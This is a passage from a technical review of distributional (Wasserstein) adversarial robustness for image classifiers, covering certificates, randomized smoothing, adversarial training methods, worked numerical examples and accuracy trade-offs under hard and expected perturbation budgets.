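Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations instead, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the kink with a curve. Since L is hard to determine for a whole network, they check concavity approximately by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training input. On a small synthetic data set, an ELU network passed this check at every training point, and its certificate almost matched the worst-case test loss near the budget the penalised attack used.

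On MNIST, the penalised loss was concave for 98% of the training images at the penalty weight Sinha and colleagues chose. For the other 2%, the search for its maximum could have stopped too early. Their certificate curves also omit the term for sampling error, which they admit may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. A bound on the worst-case loss over a fixed test set does not need that term, but it still requires the true maximum for every test image.

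The method does not extend to mean budgets. Squared distance curves upwards, so subtracting enough of it cancels any upward curvature in a smooth loss. Plain distance grows linearly along each direction, so subtracting it cancels none. A root-mean-square certificate can still cover a mean budget if no input can move further than some distance D. The average squared distance is then at most D times the average distance, so a certificate for a root-mean-square budget of √(Dε) covers a mean budget of ε. With D = 10, covering a mean budget of just 0.01 requires a certificate for a root-mean-square budget of about 0.32.

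A certified upper bound on the average cross-entropy also bounds the error rate. A misclassified input has a correct-label probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the average is certified to be at most 0.1, then at most about 14.4% of the inputs (0.1/0.693) can be misclassified. This bound can be loose, because the same average can come from a few confident mistakes or from many correct predictions made with low confidence.

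### Certificates from the steepest slope

A simpler certificate uses only the Lipschitz constant K, the steepest slope of the loss. Under the hard budget and every expected budget, V(ε) is at most V(0) + Kε, because the average distance cannot exceed ε. ReLU networks can have a finite K because their slope changes abruptly at kinks but stays finite.

It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. The standard shortcut is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. In earlier versions of their paper, Le and colleagues describe this as fast but typically loose for deep networks, since it ignores the data. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a distance by a factor of 2, so the shortcut gives 4, although the two layers together leave every distance unchanged.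 With ten layers alternating in this way, the shortcut gives 1,024, while the true factor is still 1.

Tighter methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, and the slope in each region is easy to compute. Under a hard budget, only the regions within ε of an input matter, so an evaluator can ignore steep parts of the network that are further away. An adversary with an expected budget can reach those parts by moving a small share of the data further than ε.

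Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most 0.2 within a distance of 0.5 from every input. An adversary with a hard budget of 0.05 can then raise the average loss by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. An adversary with a mean budget of 0.05 might find a loss of 1 just beyond distance 0.5, starting from inputs with a loss near 0. The loss could then rise by up to 1/0.5 = 2 per unit of distance, so the best guarantee from this information is that the average loss rises by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Knowing the exact slopes near the data would not improve this guarantee.

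In earlier versions of their paper, Le and colleagues claimed to overcome much of this difficulty. For ReLU networks, they claimed exact worst-case bounds, using Lipschitz constants that depend on the data and on the pattern of active units. For networks with smooth activations, they described the worst-case loss in terms of the slopes that the network approaches along rays far from the data. They presented this second result as the first tractable analysis of its kind.

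The latest version keeps neither claim, and the quantity it computes is a lower bound on robust error. The earlier certificates therefore shouldn't count as established results. The paper also cites 2026 work by Chu et al. that gives conditions under which the worst-case loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The applications of that work include linear classifiers with logistic and hinge losses, so it does not fill the gap for deep networks.

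### Certificates from random noise

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid both smoothness and Lipschitz constants by changing how the model makes predictions. Their model adds random noise to each input and classifies a single noisy copy, so the same photograph may receive different labels on different runs. The underlying network, which they call the base model, can have any architecture.

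Let h(x) be the probability that the base model correctly classifies a noisy copy of x. The accuracy of the randomised model is the average of h. The proof that this average cannot fall quickly has three steps.

First, moving the input from x to x′ changes the distribution of its noisy copies. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. One such event is that the base model is correct on the noisy copy, so h(x) and h(x′) differ by at most this distance.

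Second, suppose that a function ψ, which never decreases as distance grows, bounds this quantity, so that two inputs a distance d apart have noise distributions with a total variation distance of at most ψ(d). Averaging over all the pairs in a coupling gives

fall in accuracy ≤ average of ψ(d).

Third, if ψ is also concave, Jensen's inequality says that the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. A mean budget keeps the average distance to at most ε, and therefore

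fall in accuracy ≤ average of ψ(d) ≤ ψ(average of d) ≤ ψ(ε).

The theorem holds for an expected budget because ψ is concave. The adversary can perturb some inputs less and others more, but each additional unit of distance on one input adds no more to ψ than the unit before it. Concentrating the budget on some inputs therefore cannot raise the average of ψ above ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and Euclidean distance between images, the function is

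ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Φ(0.25) is about 0.599, so accuracy falls by at most 19.7 percentage points. Doubling σ reduces the largest possible fall to 9.9 points, and doubling ε raises it to 38.3.

More noise gives a better bound on the fall, but it makes the images harder to classify even without an attack. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, more than 100 times the average movement of 0.25 in the example. The guarantee is useful only if the network can still recognise images with this much noise added.

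The certificate is also weaker for ℓ∞ budgets than for Euclidean ones. On CIFAR-10, researchers commonly let every pixel value change by up to 8/255, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach 1.74. With σ = 0.5, the bound then allows a fall of 91.8 points, so it guarantees almost nothing.

### How tight the noise certificate is

The theorem gives the same number for the hard, root-mean-square and mean budgets, although the three adversaries usually do different amounts of damage. This is because it uses only the average accuracy and does not account for how reliably the base model classifies the noisy copies of each input.

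With that extra information, we can separate the adversaries. If the base model is correct on a share p of the Gaussian noisy copies of an input, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that after a move of length d it is still correct on at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of them. Suppose p is 99% for every input, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25 as before. Under the hard budget, the guaranteed accuracy is 96.6%, a fall of 2.4 points. Under the mean budget, the adversary does best by moving about 15% of the inputs by about 1.65 each and ignoring the rest, which can lower accuracy by 12.5 points. The general theorem allows 19.7 points in both cases.

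These inputs are all equally hard to disturb, so the difference between 2.4 and 12.5 points comes entirely from concentrating the budget on fewer inputs. A small perturbation barely affects a prediction that is correct 99% of the time, but a larger one can make it wrong most of the time.

The sharper calculation takes much more computation because it requires an estimate of p for every input, and therefore many noisy copies of each. The theorem requires only the overall accuracy, so one noisy copy per input is enough. Kumar and colleagues computed a certificate for a whole distribution from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, with 99.9% confidence. They say existing smoothing methods need roughly that many samples to certify a single input.

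### Experiments with attacks and colour shifts

In their adversarial experiments, Kumar and colleagues attacked ResNet-110 networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, an ordinary undefended network. They ran a Carlini–Wagner attack on each image and kept the altered image only if the Euclidean change was below a cut-off. This is the threshold rule from earlier, applied to estimated distances. They varied the cut-off to plot accuracy against average distance moved.

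Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) added results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, in *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, the conference version of the same work. To put the attack on the same scale as a certificate for the whole population, they calculated a 99% confidence upper bound on the population's average distance instead of using the test-set average.

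The certified accuracy of the randomised network was well above the measured accuracy of an undefended network under attack. Both papers give these results as curves, without a table of values. The guarantee is meaningful because the attack succeeds against the undefended network at budgets where the randomised network has a proven lower bound on accuracy. But an undefended network is easy to beat, and the gap doesn't show how close the bound is to the randomised network's true accuracy under attack.

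Kumar and colleagues also attacked the randomised models. The threshold rule does not apply directly to these models because their predictions are random, so moving farther makes an error more likely but never guarantees one. Their attack tried 16 lengths, from 1/8 to 2, and estimated the error rate at each length from 100 noisy copies. It then used the greatest length at which the added error per unit of distance was above a cut-off. The attack considers only a limited set of moves, so it gives an upper bound on the true accuracy, while the certificate gives a lower bound.

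The same theorem covers changes other than small pixel differences, provided that the noise is of the same kind as the change. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues choose three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. They multiply each channel by 2 raised to its number, then rescale the image so that its greatest intensity is 1. The distance is the Euclidean length of the vector formed by the three numbers. For example, (1, −1, 0) doubles red, halves green and leaves blue unchanged before rescaling, for a distance of about 1.41.

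In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the random colour noise had a standard deviation of 10 on this scale. By the formula for ψ, an average shift of 1.41 lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 points. Such a shift can be very large in pixel distance, which would make a pixel-space certificate useless against it. The colour certificate covers only colour shifts, because the distance between two images is infinite if no colour shift turns one into the other.

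Noise this strong often makes one channel hundreds of times brighter than another. Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing one channel at random, scaling its maximum to 1 and setting the other two to zero. A colour shift only rescales the chosen channel, and setting its maximum to 1 undoes that, so the noisy copies of an image have the same distribution before and after the shift. The function ψ is then zero, and they certified 87.1% accuracy against colour shifts of any size. Rotating all the hues by a random angle gave 87.9% against hue shifts of any size. In these two cases, a hard budget and an expected budget give the same result because larger shifts don't help the adversary.

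For brightness and saturation, drawing two shifts uniformly between 0 and a limit a gives ψ(ε) = ε/a, capped at 1. At a = 12, each unit of average shift can lower accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues compared these certificates with the measured accuracy of networks under random colour, hue and brightness changes. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy of a network trained normally and fairly close to that of one trained on randomly shifted images. An adversary could choose worse shifts than random ones, so the measured figures probably overstate how well both networks would withstand an attack.

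### Turning certified radii into an average guarantee

Researchers have developed many more certificates for hard budgets than for expected-distortion constraints. An evaluator can reuse the hard-budget certificates under an expected-distortion constraint if each gives a certified radius, a distance within which a particular input stays correctly classified. This radius is a lower bound on the input's distance to error, and the knapsack rule of Ho-Nguyen and Wright converts these bounds into a lower bound on accuracy.

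The calculation below follows from that rule and is not a published experiment. Suppose 60% of inputs have a certified radius of 0.5, 20% have a radius of 0.25, and 20% have none. We treat the last group as errors from the start, even if the model classifies some of them correctly, which leaves 80% counted as correct.

With ε = 0.05, the hard-budget adversary cannot cause an error on any certified input, so the guaranteed accuracy is 80%. The mean-budget adversary must move each input in the middle group by at least 0.25 to cause an error. It can therefore cause new errors on at most 0.05/0.25 = 20% of all inputs, and the guaranteed accuracy is 60%. With a root-mean-square budget, the adversary can cause new errors on at most 0.05²/0.25² = 4% of all inputs, so the guaranteed accuracy is 76%.

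| Budget ε | Hard | Root-mean-square | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 49% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 29% | 10% |

Any misclassified probability that came from a certified input must have moved beyond that input's radius, so its distortion was at least the radius to the power p. Replacing the true distances with the radii therefore never overstates the distortion needed to cause an error, which is why these numbers hold for any attack. The guarantee is exact if each radius equals the true distance to error, and becomes looser as the radii fall further short of it.

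Many hard-budget evaluations test each input at only one radius and report the share that passes. That is enough for a hard budget, but it can weaken the guarantee for an expected budget. If the evaluator in the example had tested only the radius 0.25, the same 80% of inputs would have passed, but the guarantee for a mean budget of 0.1 would have been 80% − 0.1/0.25 = 40% instead of the 50% in the table. Finding the largest radius at which each input passes improves an expected-budget guarantee even when that radius is far above ε.

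Both of the previous methods can give certified radii. If the correct label's lead over every other label falls by at most K per unit of distance, an input with a lead of a has a certified radius of a/K. For Gaussian noise, we can replace the single random prediction with the label that the base model gives most often across many noisy copies. If the base model is correct on a share p of the copies, the Neyman–Pearson formula stays above one half for distances less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

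With p = 99% for every input and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16. An adversary with a hard budget of ε = 0.25 therefore cannot change the majority label, while a single noisy prediction has a guaranteed accuracy of 96.6%. If ε instead limits the mean perturbation, the single prediction has the higher guaranteed accuracy, at 86.5% compared with 78.5% for the majority label. This advantage of randomness also matters when training models.

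### Why a first-order lower bound is not a certificate

Bai and colleagues propose a lower bound on accuracy under attack that is based on the sensitivity formula and takes much less computation. Let A be the accuracy without an attack, C the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. The overall average loss is V(0) = A × C + (1 − A) × W, which rearranges to A = (W − V(0))/(W − C).

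Suppose a small attack turns some correct images into errors without noticeably changing C or W. The same equation then holds with V(ε) in place of V(0), and dividing one by the other gives

(accuracy under attack)/(accuracy without attack) ≈ (W − V(ε))/(W − V(0)).

An evaluator can replace V(ε) with its first-order approximation, V(0) + ε × rate, and compute every remaining quantity from one gradient per image. Bai and colleagues prove that the true ratio is at least as large as the ratio computed this way, apart from an error that shrinks faster than ε as ε approaches zero.

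The theorem does not bound that error at any particular ε. For example, suppose a model misclassifies 1% of images, each of the other 99% lies exactly 0.1 from its nearest error, and the loss is smooth but completely flat at the original images. The rate is then zero, so the formula gives an accuracy of 99% at every budget. But an adversary with a root-mean-square budget can turn a share ε²/0.1² = 100ε² of all images into new errors, until no correct images are left. This share shrinks faster than ε, as the theorem requires, but at ε = 0.08 it is 64%, as calculated earlier for this distance, which reduces the true accuracy to 35%.

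Confident classifiers trained with cross-entropy can resemble this example. An evaluator cannot fix the problem by replacing V(ε) with the loss that an attack reaches, because attacks can only underestimate the worst case, and underestimating V(ε) makes the predicted accuracy too high.

A guarantee at a fixed budget needs an explicit limit on the remainder of the first-order approximation. For a root-mean-square budget, the earlier bound limits the remainder to Lε²/2. If the average cross-entropy is 0.1, the root-mean-square gradient size is 0.5, L is 10 and ε is 0.1, the first-order approximation of the worst-case loss is 0.15. Dividing this by log 2 suggests an error rate of at most 21.6%. Adding the remainder limit of 0.05 raises the loss bound to 0.20 and gives a proven limit of 28.9% on the error rate.

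## Training a model against each adversary

Suppose that inputs lie on a line and belong to two equally common classes. Inputs labelled +1 are normally distributed around 1 and those labelled −1 around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. One classifier, the threshold, predicts +1 for inputs above 0 and −1 for inputs below. Another, the ramp, answers at random, and its probability of predicting +1 rises linearly from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of +1. The adversary knows these probabilities but must alter the input before the ramp draws its answer, so the loss is the probability of a wrong answer. The table gives the error rates for ε = 0.25.

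| Attack | Threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Hard budget | 6.7% | 17.4% |
| Root-mean-square budget | 28.3% | 19.4% |
| Mean budget | 44.3% | 22.5% |

The threshold is better without an attack and under the hard budget, while the ramp is better under both expected budgets.

### Where the figures come from

By symmetry, we need only consider the +1 class. Its inputs are x = 1 + 0.5z, where z is a standard normal variable.

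The threshold misclassifies inputs below 0, where z is below −2, and Φ(−2) is 2.3%. A hard budget of 0.25 also reaches the inputs between 0 and 0.25, which raises the error to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. Under the mean budget, the adversary turns every input between 0 and some distance t into an error, and t must use up the whole budget. With b = 2(t − 1) and φ for the standard normal density, this condition is

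Φ(b) − Φ(−2) + 0.5 × [φ(2) − φ(b)] = 0.25.

The solution is b ≈ −0.143, so t is about 0.93 and the error is Φ(b), or 44.3%.

The ramp misclassifies an input at x with probability (1 − x)/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and never when x is above 1. Inputs below −1 are too rare to matter. The average error is therefore the average of max(0, −z)/4, which is 0.399/4, or 10.0%. Under the hard budget, the adversary moves every input left by 0.25, and the average error becomes the average of max(0, 0.5 − z)/4, or 17.4%. Under the mean budget, a move of length m adds at most m/2 to the probability of an error, so the average error rises by at most 12.5 percentage points. The adversary achieves this maximum by moving only inputs that start between −1 and 1, which raises the average error to 22.5%.

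The threshold is vulnerable to a mean budget because an input just above 0 becomes a certain error after a tiny move. The adversary turns 42% of inputs into errors with an average move of only 0.59. Against the ramp, each unit of movement adds at most half an error. The hard-budget adversary gains little from the threshold's weakness because only 4.4% of inputs lie between 0 and 0.25. Under a mean budget, both classifiers have an error of 11% at an ε of about 0.02, and the ramp is better above that.

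Aolaritei and colleagues cite results showing that, for convex losses, training against a mean budget is equivalent to penalising the steepest slope of the loss. The error probability here is not convex, but training against a mean budget still favours gentler slopes. The threshold's error jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, while the ramp's error rises gradually over a distance of 2.

The ramp's advantage depends on its random answers. If it always gave the more probable label, it would be identical to the threshold, with an error of 44.3% under the mean budget. Most image classifiers give the most probable label, so training that only makes their probabilities change more gradually can lower the worst-case loss without preventing any errors.

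### Adversarial training with a hard budget

Ordinary training draws a small batch of examples, computes how their average loss changes with the model's weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Adversarial training adds an attack to every round:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Search within distance ε of each example for the altered version with the highest loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered examples with respect to the weights.
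4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then draw a new batch.

The search in step 2 may take one gradient step, as in the fast gradient sign method, or many, as in projected gradient descent. Step 3 treats the altered examples as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which alterations are worst. This is valid for a smooth loss with a single worst point, because the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that point. Sinha and colleagues prove this for the penalised loss. With a hard budget and a deep network, there may be many local maxima, and if the search stops at one that is not the highest, the model trains against a weaker attack.

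### Training with a fixed penalty

Sinha and colleagues' method changes only step 2. The search has no distance limit and instead maximises the penalised loss described earlier, which subtracts γ times the squared distance from the model's loss.

When γ is large enough that every search has a single peak, the method has a convergence guarantee. For a network, whose loss is not convex in the weights, the average squared gradient of the training objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, the same rate as in ordinary stochastic gradient training. It shrinks only to a floor that depends on how accurately the search finds its maximum. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as it does without an adversary, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

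Their first experiment used points in a plane, labelled by whether they fall inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. About 70% of the points were inside, so a robust boundary should lie further out, where fewer points can cross it. The penalty method pushed the boundary further out than ordinary training or one-step adversarial training did. The boundary was nearly symmetrical with smooth activations but remained uneven with ReLU activations, which the guarantee does not cover.

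On MNIST, they set the hard budget of the competing methods to the root-mean-square distance that the penalised adversary moved the training images. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy without an attack. The penalty method had the lowest error under projected gradient attacks with either Euclidean or ℓ∞ budgets. The differences narrowed when they trained with a smaller γ, at which the search lost its single peak on more than 10% of images. Compared with methods trained for large ℓ∞ budgets, the penalty method did better under small attacks and worse under large ones.

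These comparisons count errors under hard-budget attacks, even though the training adversary could move some images further than others. Sinha and colleagues also ran penalised attacks and found that these moved images much less on their network than on the others, in some cases by orders of magnitude. This shows that their network's loss is flatter around the test images, but it does not measure how many errors an expected budget would allow.

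They also applied the method to a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. During training, the adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. When they doubled the pole's mass after training, the robust controller lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. Under much stronger gravity, the averages were 399 and 190. These tests measure whether the training carries over to an unfamiliar environment, since no adversary chose the physical changes.

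### Storing a budget for each example

Staib and Jegelka keep the expected budget itself, but it constrains the whole training set, while each round of training uses only one batch. They therefore store for each example the distance it may currently move, which starts at ε. In each round, the algorithm adds up the p-th powers of the stored distances in the batch and searches for the worst joint perturbation whose distances, raised to the p-th power, add up to at most that sum. It then stores the new distances and adjusts the weights.

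Suppose a batch contains two images, each with a stored distance of 0.1, and the budget is root-mean-square. Their squared distances can then sum to at most 0.02. If the loss rises three times as fast for the first image, the best one-step attack moves the first image by 0.134 and the second by 0.045. These new distances are stored for each image's next batch. Over many rounds, distortion can pass between images that never appear together, but the total never exceeds the original budget.

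The one-step version takes about as long as the fast gradient sign method. The iterative version uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the attack that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss and moves part of the way towards it. Small batches made the one-step version unstable and could harm accuracy even on unaltered images. Staib and Jegelka suggest that larger batches let the algorithm reallocate more of the budget at once.

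They trained networks on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and the ℓ∞ norm, then attacked them with an iterated fast gradient method under hard budgets of various sizes. Ordinary training did worst. The one-step shared-budget method was competitive with the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues, and the Frank–Wolfe version did better than both. But standard one-step adversarial training was competitive with the Frank–Wolfe version, and standard iterative adversarial training had the lowest error of all. The order was the same under Euclidean attacks.

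Staib and Jegelka offer two explanations. Their algorithms may have failed to find the worst joint perturbation, or withstanding the stronger adversary may require more loss under a hard budget. The two-class example shows that this trade-off can occur even with perfect optimisation. The ramp's error under the hard budget is 17.4%, which is within the upper limit of 22.5% given by its error under the mean budget but far worse than the threshold's 6.7%. A fair comparison would have tested every network against both adversaries. The paper reports errors only under hard budgets, so it doesn't show whether the shared-budget networks were better against the adversary they were trained to resist.

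The stored distances give some evidence about differences between inputs. When Staib and Jegelka trained with p = 2, 3, 4 and 7, the stored distances gathered around 0.1 as p rose, and the network's errors approached those of standard one-step training. The spread at low p reflects differences in the gradients, as in the earlier formula for small budgets. It does not measure how far each image must move before it is misclassified, which a gradient at the starting point may predict badly.

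### Fine-tuning networks that already resist hard budgets

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, start from networks that others have already trained against a hard budget. Their method extends TRADES, a form of adversarial training from 2019 that minimises

(loss on the original image) + β × (difference between the predictions on the original and altered images).

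The first term of the TRADES loss rewards accuracy without an attack, and the second rewards stable predictions. Standard TRADES generates the altered images under a hard budget, while the new version uses a root-mean-square budget, with β = 6.

The training loop uses the team's 2023 scaled-gradient attack with the rectified DLR loss. The weight updates use cross-entropy instead, because the rectified loss is flat on misclassified images and provides no gradient for correcting them.

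The scaled-gradient attack needs the root mean square of the gradient sizes over the whole training set, and this changes after every update. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training images, then set the budget of each batch to

ε × (root-mean-square gradient size in the batch)/(root-mean-square gradient size in the training set).

With ε = 8/255, a batch whose gradients are 1.5 times the usual size gets a budget of 12/255. If the weights stayed fixed and the estimate were exact, the average squared budget over equal batches would be ε², so the combined attack would be allowed. On the five networks tested, splitting the budget this way left accuracy 0 to 7 percentage points higher than attacking all the images together did.

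Two of the five networks, the original TRADES network and one by Chen and Lee (2024), had been trained only on CIFAR-10. One by Gowal et al. (2020) had used additional photographs, and those by Cui et al. (2023) and Wang et al. (2023) had each used 20 million synthetic images. Fine-tuning used only CIFAR-10 and lasted at most 20 passes through the training images. It began either by resetting the last layer to random weights and training only that layer, or by adding slight noise to all the weights and training all of them. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

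| Network | No attack | Hard budget | Root-mean-square budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Gowal et al. (2020) | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| Cui et al. (2023) | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
| Wang et al. (2023) | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

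Every network gained accuracy under the root-mean-square budget and lost accuracy without an attack. Hard-budget accuracy rose for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three. Bai and colleagues attribute this fall to the narrower data used in fine-tuning. That is plausible, but a conflict between the two objectives would produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning with standard TRADES on the same data could distinguish these explanations, and would also show how much of the first two networks' improvement came from more training.

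The size of the gains is uncertain for two more reasons. First, the table reports the best of eight configurations for each network. Second, the root-mean-square figures come from a 20-step version of the 2023 attack, which also generated the training examples. That attack misses many errors that the two-stage attack of Le and colleagues finds. The fine-tuned networks may have learned to resist the weaker attack in particular, so the two-stage attack would be a much better test.

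To train a model against both adversaries, one could add a second stability term to the TRADES objective so that each budget has its own. Bai and colleagues write down this combined objective but leave it for later work because training from scratch with it would take far more computation.

### The lowest error any model can reach

Training can fail because the method is poor or because the task is impossible. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest error that any two-class classifier can have under a hard budget of ε. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog lie within 2ε of each other, the adversary can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier must then give them the same label and get one wrong.

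To find the lowest error, we match as many cats as possible with dogs within 2ε, using each image only once. With ten images of each class and six matched pairs, every classifier gets at least six of the twenty wrong. By the theorem, some classifier gets exactly six wrong if we place no restriction on its form. Pydi and Jog also use optimal transport to study the best classifier under attack. Dohmatob (2020) derives similar formulas in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, and also derives lower bounds that depend on the geometry of the classes.

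Bhagoji and colleagues applied the matching to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. As the Euclidean budget grew, the errors of adversarially trained networks rose further above the lower limit. On CIFAR-10, training failed to converge at budgets above 1.5, well below the budget at which the limit reached 50%. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the classes were so well separated that the limit was uninformative. The overlap between these images therefore does not explain the errors of current networks. However, the limit applies only to the chosen sample, which a classifier could memorise. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, and the limit for new images could be higher.

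For the two classes on a line, the adversary can shift every input 0.25 towards the other class, leaving normal distributions centred on 0.75 and −0.75. No classifier, randomized or not, can separate these with an error below Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%. The threshold has this error, so it is the best possible classifier under the hard budget.

The matching argument also gives the limit under a mean budget, if we count the distance between paired inputs against the budget instead of forbidding distant pairs. The following figures are our own calculation, not a published result. Where the two distributions already overlap, matching uses none of the budget. The adversary then pairs the remaining +1 inputs just above 0 with the −1 inputs at the mirror-image positions and moves each pair to a common point. With a mean budget of 0.25, it can pair everything within 0.93 of 0. At that point 44.8% of each class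 is indistinguishable from the other, and a classifier must get half of those inputs wrong, so the lowest attainable error is 22.4%. A ramp from −0.93 to 0.93 achieves this error, and the original ramp comes within 0.1 percentage points of it.

The threshold classifier's error is 6.7% under the hard budget and 44.3% under the mean budget, a difference of 37.6 points. Of these, 15.7 are unavoidable, because even the best classifier has an error of 22.4% under the mean budget. The other 21.9 come from using a classifier suited to the hard-budget adversary.

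### The cost in clean accuracy

Under the hard budget, the threshold has the lowest possible error both with and without an attack, so robustness doesn't require accepting more error on clean inputs. Under the mean budget, reducing the error under attack increases the error on clean inputs, and the width of the ramp controls this tradeoff. All the figures below use ε = 0.25.

| Ramp from | No attack | Hard budget | Mean budget |
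|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 (threshold) | 2.3% | 6.7% | 44.3% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 4.1% | 9.8% | 27.8% |
| −0.93 to 0.93 | 9.0% | 16.3% | 22.4% |
| −1 to 1 | 10.0% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

The ramp from −0.5 to 0.5 adds only 1.8 points to the error without an attack and removes 16.5 points under the mean budget. Widening it to 0.93 adds another 4.9 points to the error without an attack but removes only 5.4 more under the mean budget.

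Mehrabi and colleagues study the same kind of data under a root-mean-square budget. They prove that the trade-off vanishes when both classes have the same spread in every direction and the adversary's limit is on Euclidean distance. Their theorem doesn't conflict with the result above because it covers only linear classifiers with a sharp boundary through the origin. In one dimension, the only sensible classifier of that kind is the threshold, so no trade-off can arise. The theorem doesn't cover the ramp, which has a lower error than the threshold under a root-mean-square budget too (19.4% against 28.3%).

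Linear classifiers face a trade-off under either constraint when the adversary's distance does not match the shape of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues show why for a hard budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the adversary change every feature by up to ε at once. This makes features whose class averages are within ε of 0 useless, even if they were informative together.

Suppose one feature has class averages of ±1, another 100 have averages of ±0.1, and all have independent noise with standard deviation 1. Without an attack, a classifier that uses all the features has an error of 7.9%, and one that uses only the first has an error of 15.9%. An adversary that can change each feature by up to ε = 0.1 can move the class averages of the 100 weak features to zero. The error then rises to 26.2% for the classifier that uses all the features and 18.4% for the one that uses only the first. Mehrabi and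 colleagues find the same kind of trade-off between accuracy with and without an attack under a root-mean-square budget with ℓ∞ distances.

They also find one in linear regression, where robustness requires smaller weights. Let y = x + noise, where x and the noise are both standard normal, and suppose the model predicts wx. Without an attack, w = 1 has the lowest squared error, 1.00. The next table compares this weight with the best weight for each adversary at ε = 0.5. The root-mean-square column uses their formula, and the hard-budget column uses the formula given earlier.

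| Weight | No attack | Hard budget | Root-mean-square budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best without an attack) | 1.00 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| 0.52 (best under the hard budget) | 1.23 | 1.76 | 1.87 |
| 0.42 (best under the root-mean-square budget) | 1.33 | 1.77 | 1.87 |

The expected budget requires a smaller weight and sacrifices more clean accuracy than the hard budget. Yet training for the wrong adversary raises the worst-case loss by less than 1% in either direction, whereas in the two-class example it at least roughly doubles the error. The mismatch matters less here because squared error has no equivalent of the inputs beside a sharp boundary, which an adversary can exploit with little distortion, and because the size of the weight limits both adversaries.

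A larger model does not necessarily remove the trade-off. Mehrabi and colleagues fitted two-layer networks with random first-layer weights to a noisy quadratic function of ten inputs. They used the first-order approximation of the worst-case loss, so the results apply to small root-mean-square budgets. Increasing the width from 250 to 1,000 units lowered the loss both with and without an attack, but did not narrow the range of best compromises between the two.

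## Sampling error and corrupted training data

All the adversaries so far altered the inputs to a trained model. Training data can also differ from the population, either by chance, because the sample is finite, or because someone has tampered with the data. Wasserstein distances measure both kinds of difference.

### How far a sample lies from the population

Suppose data take the values 0 and 1 equally often, and a sample of 100 contains 47 ones. To turn the sample into the population, we must move 3% of the probability from 0 to 1. The mean distance is therefore 0.03, the root-mean-square distance is √0.03, or about 0.17, and the maximum distance is 1. An adversary with a mean budget of 0.05 can turn the sample into the population, but one with a hard budget can do so only at ε = 1, where it may change any value into the other.

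A larger sample helps only under the expected budgets. With 10,000 values, the share of ones typically differs from one half by about 0.004, which gives a mean distance of 0.004 and a root-mean-square distance of 0.06. The maximum distance is still 1 unless the sample contains exactly 5,000 ones, which happens with a probability of only 0.8%.

The hard budget fails here because no data lie between 0 and 1. If the data were spread evenly over that interval, we could sort the sample and match it to the population in order. With 95% probability, no value would need to move more than about 0.13 for a sample of 100, or 0.014 for a sample of 10,000. A hard budget can therefore account for sampling error in data without gaps.

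Labels create a worse gap, because most of the attacks above use a distance that becomes infinite if any label changes. If cats make up 47% of a sample but 50% of the population, no expected budget includes the population either. In one classification example, *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) avoids the problem by using a distance that adds only 1 for a changed label.

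### Why the general rate is useless for images

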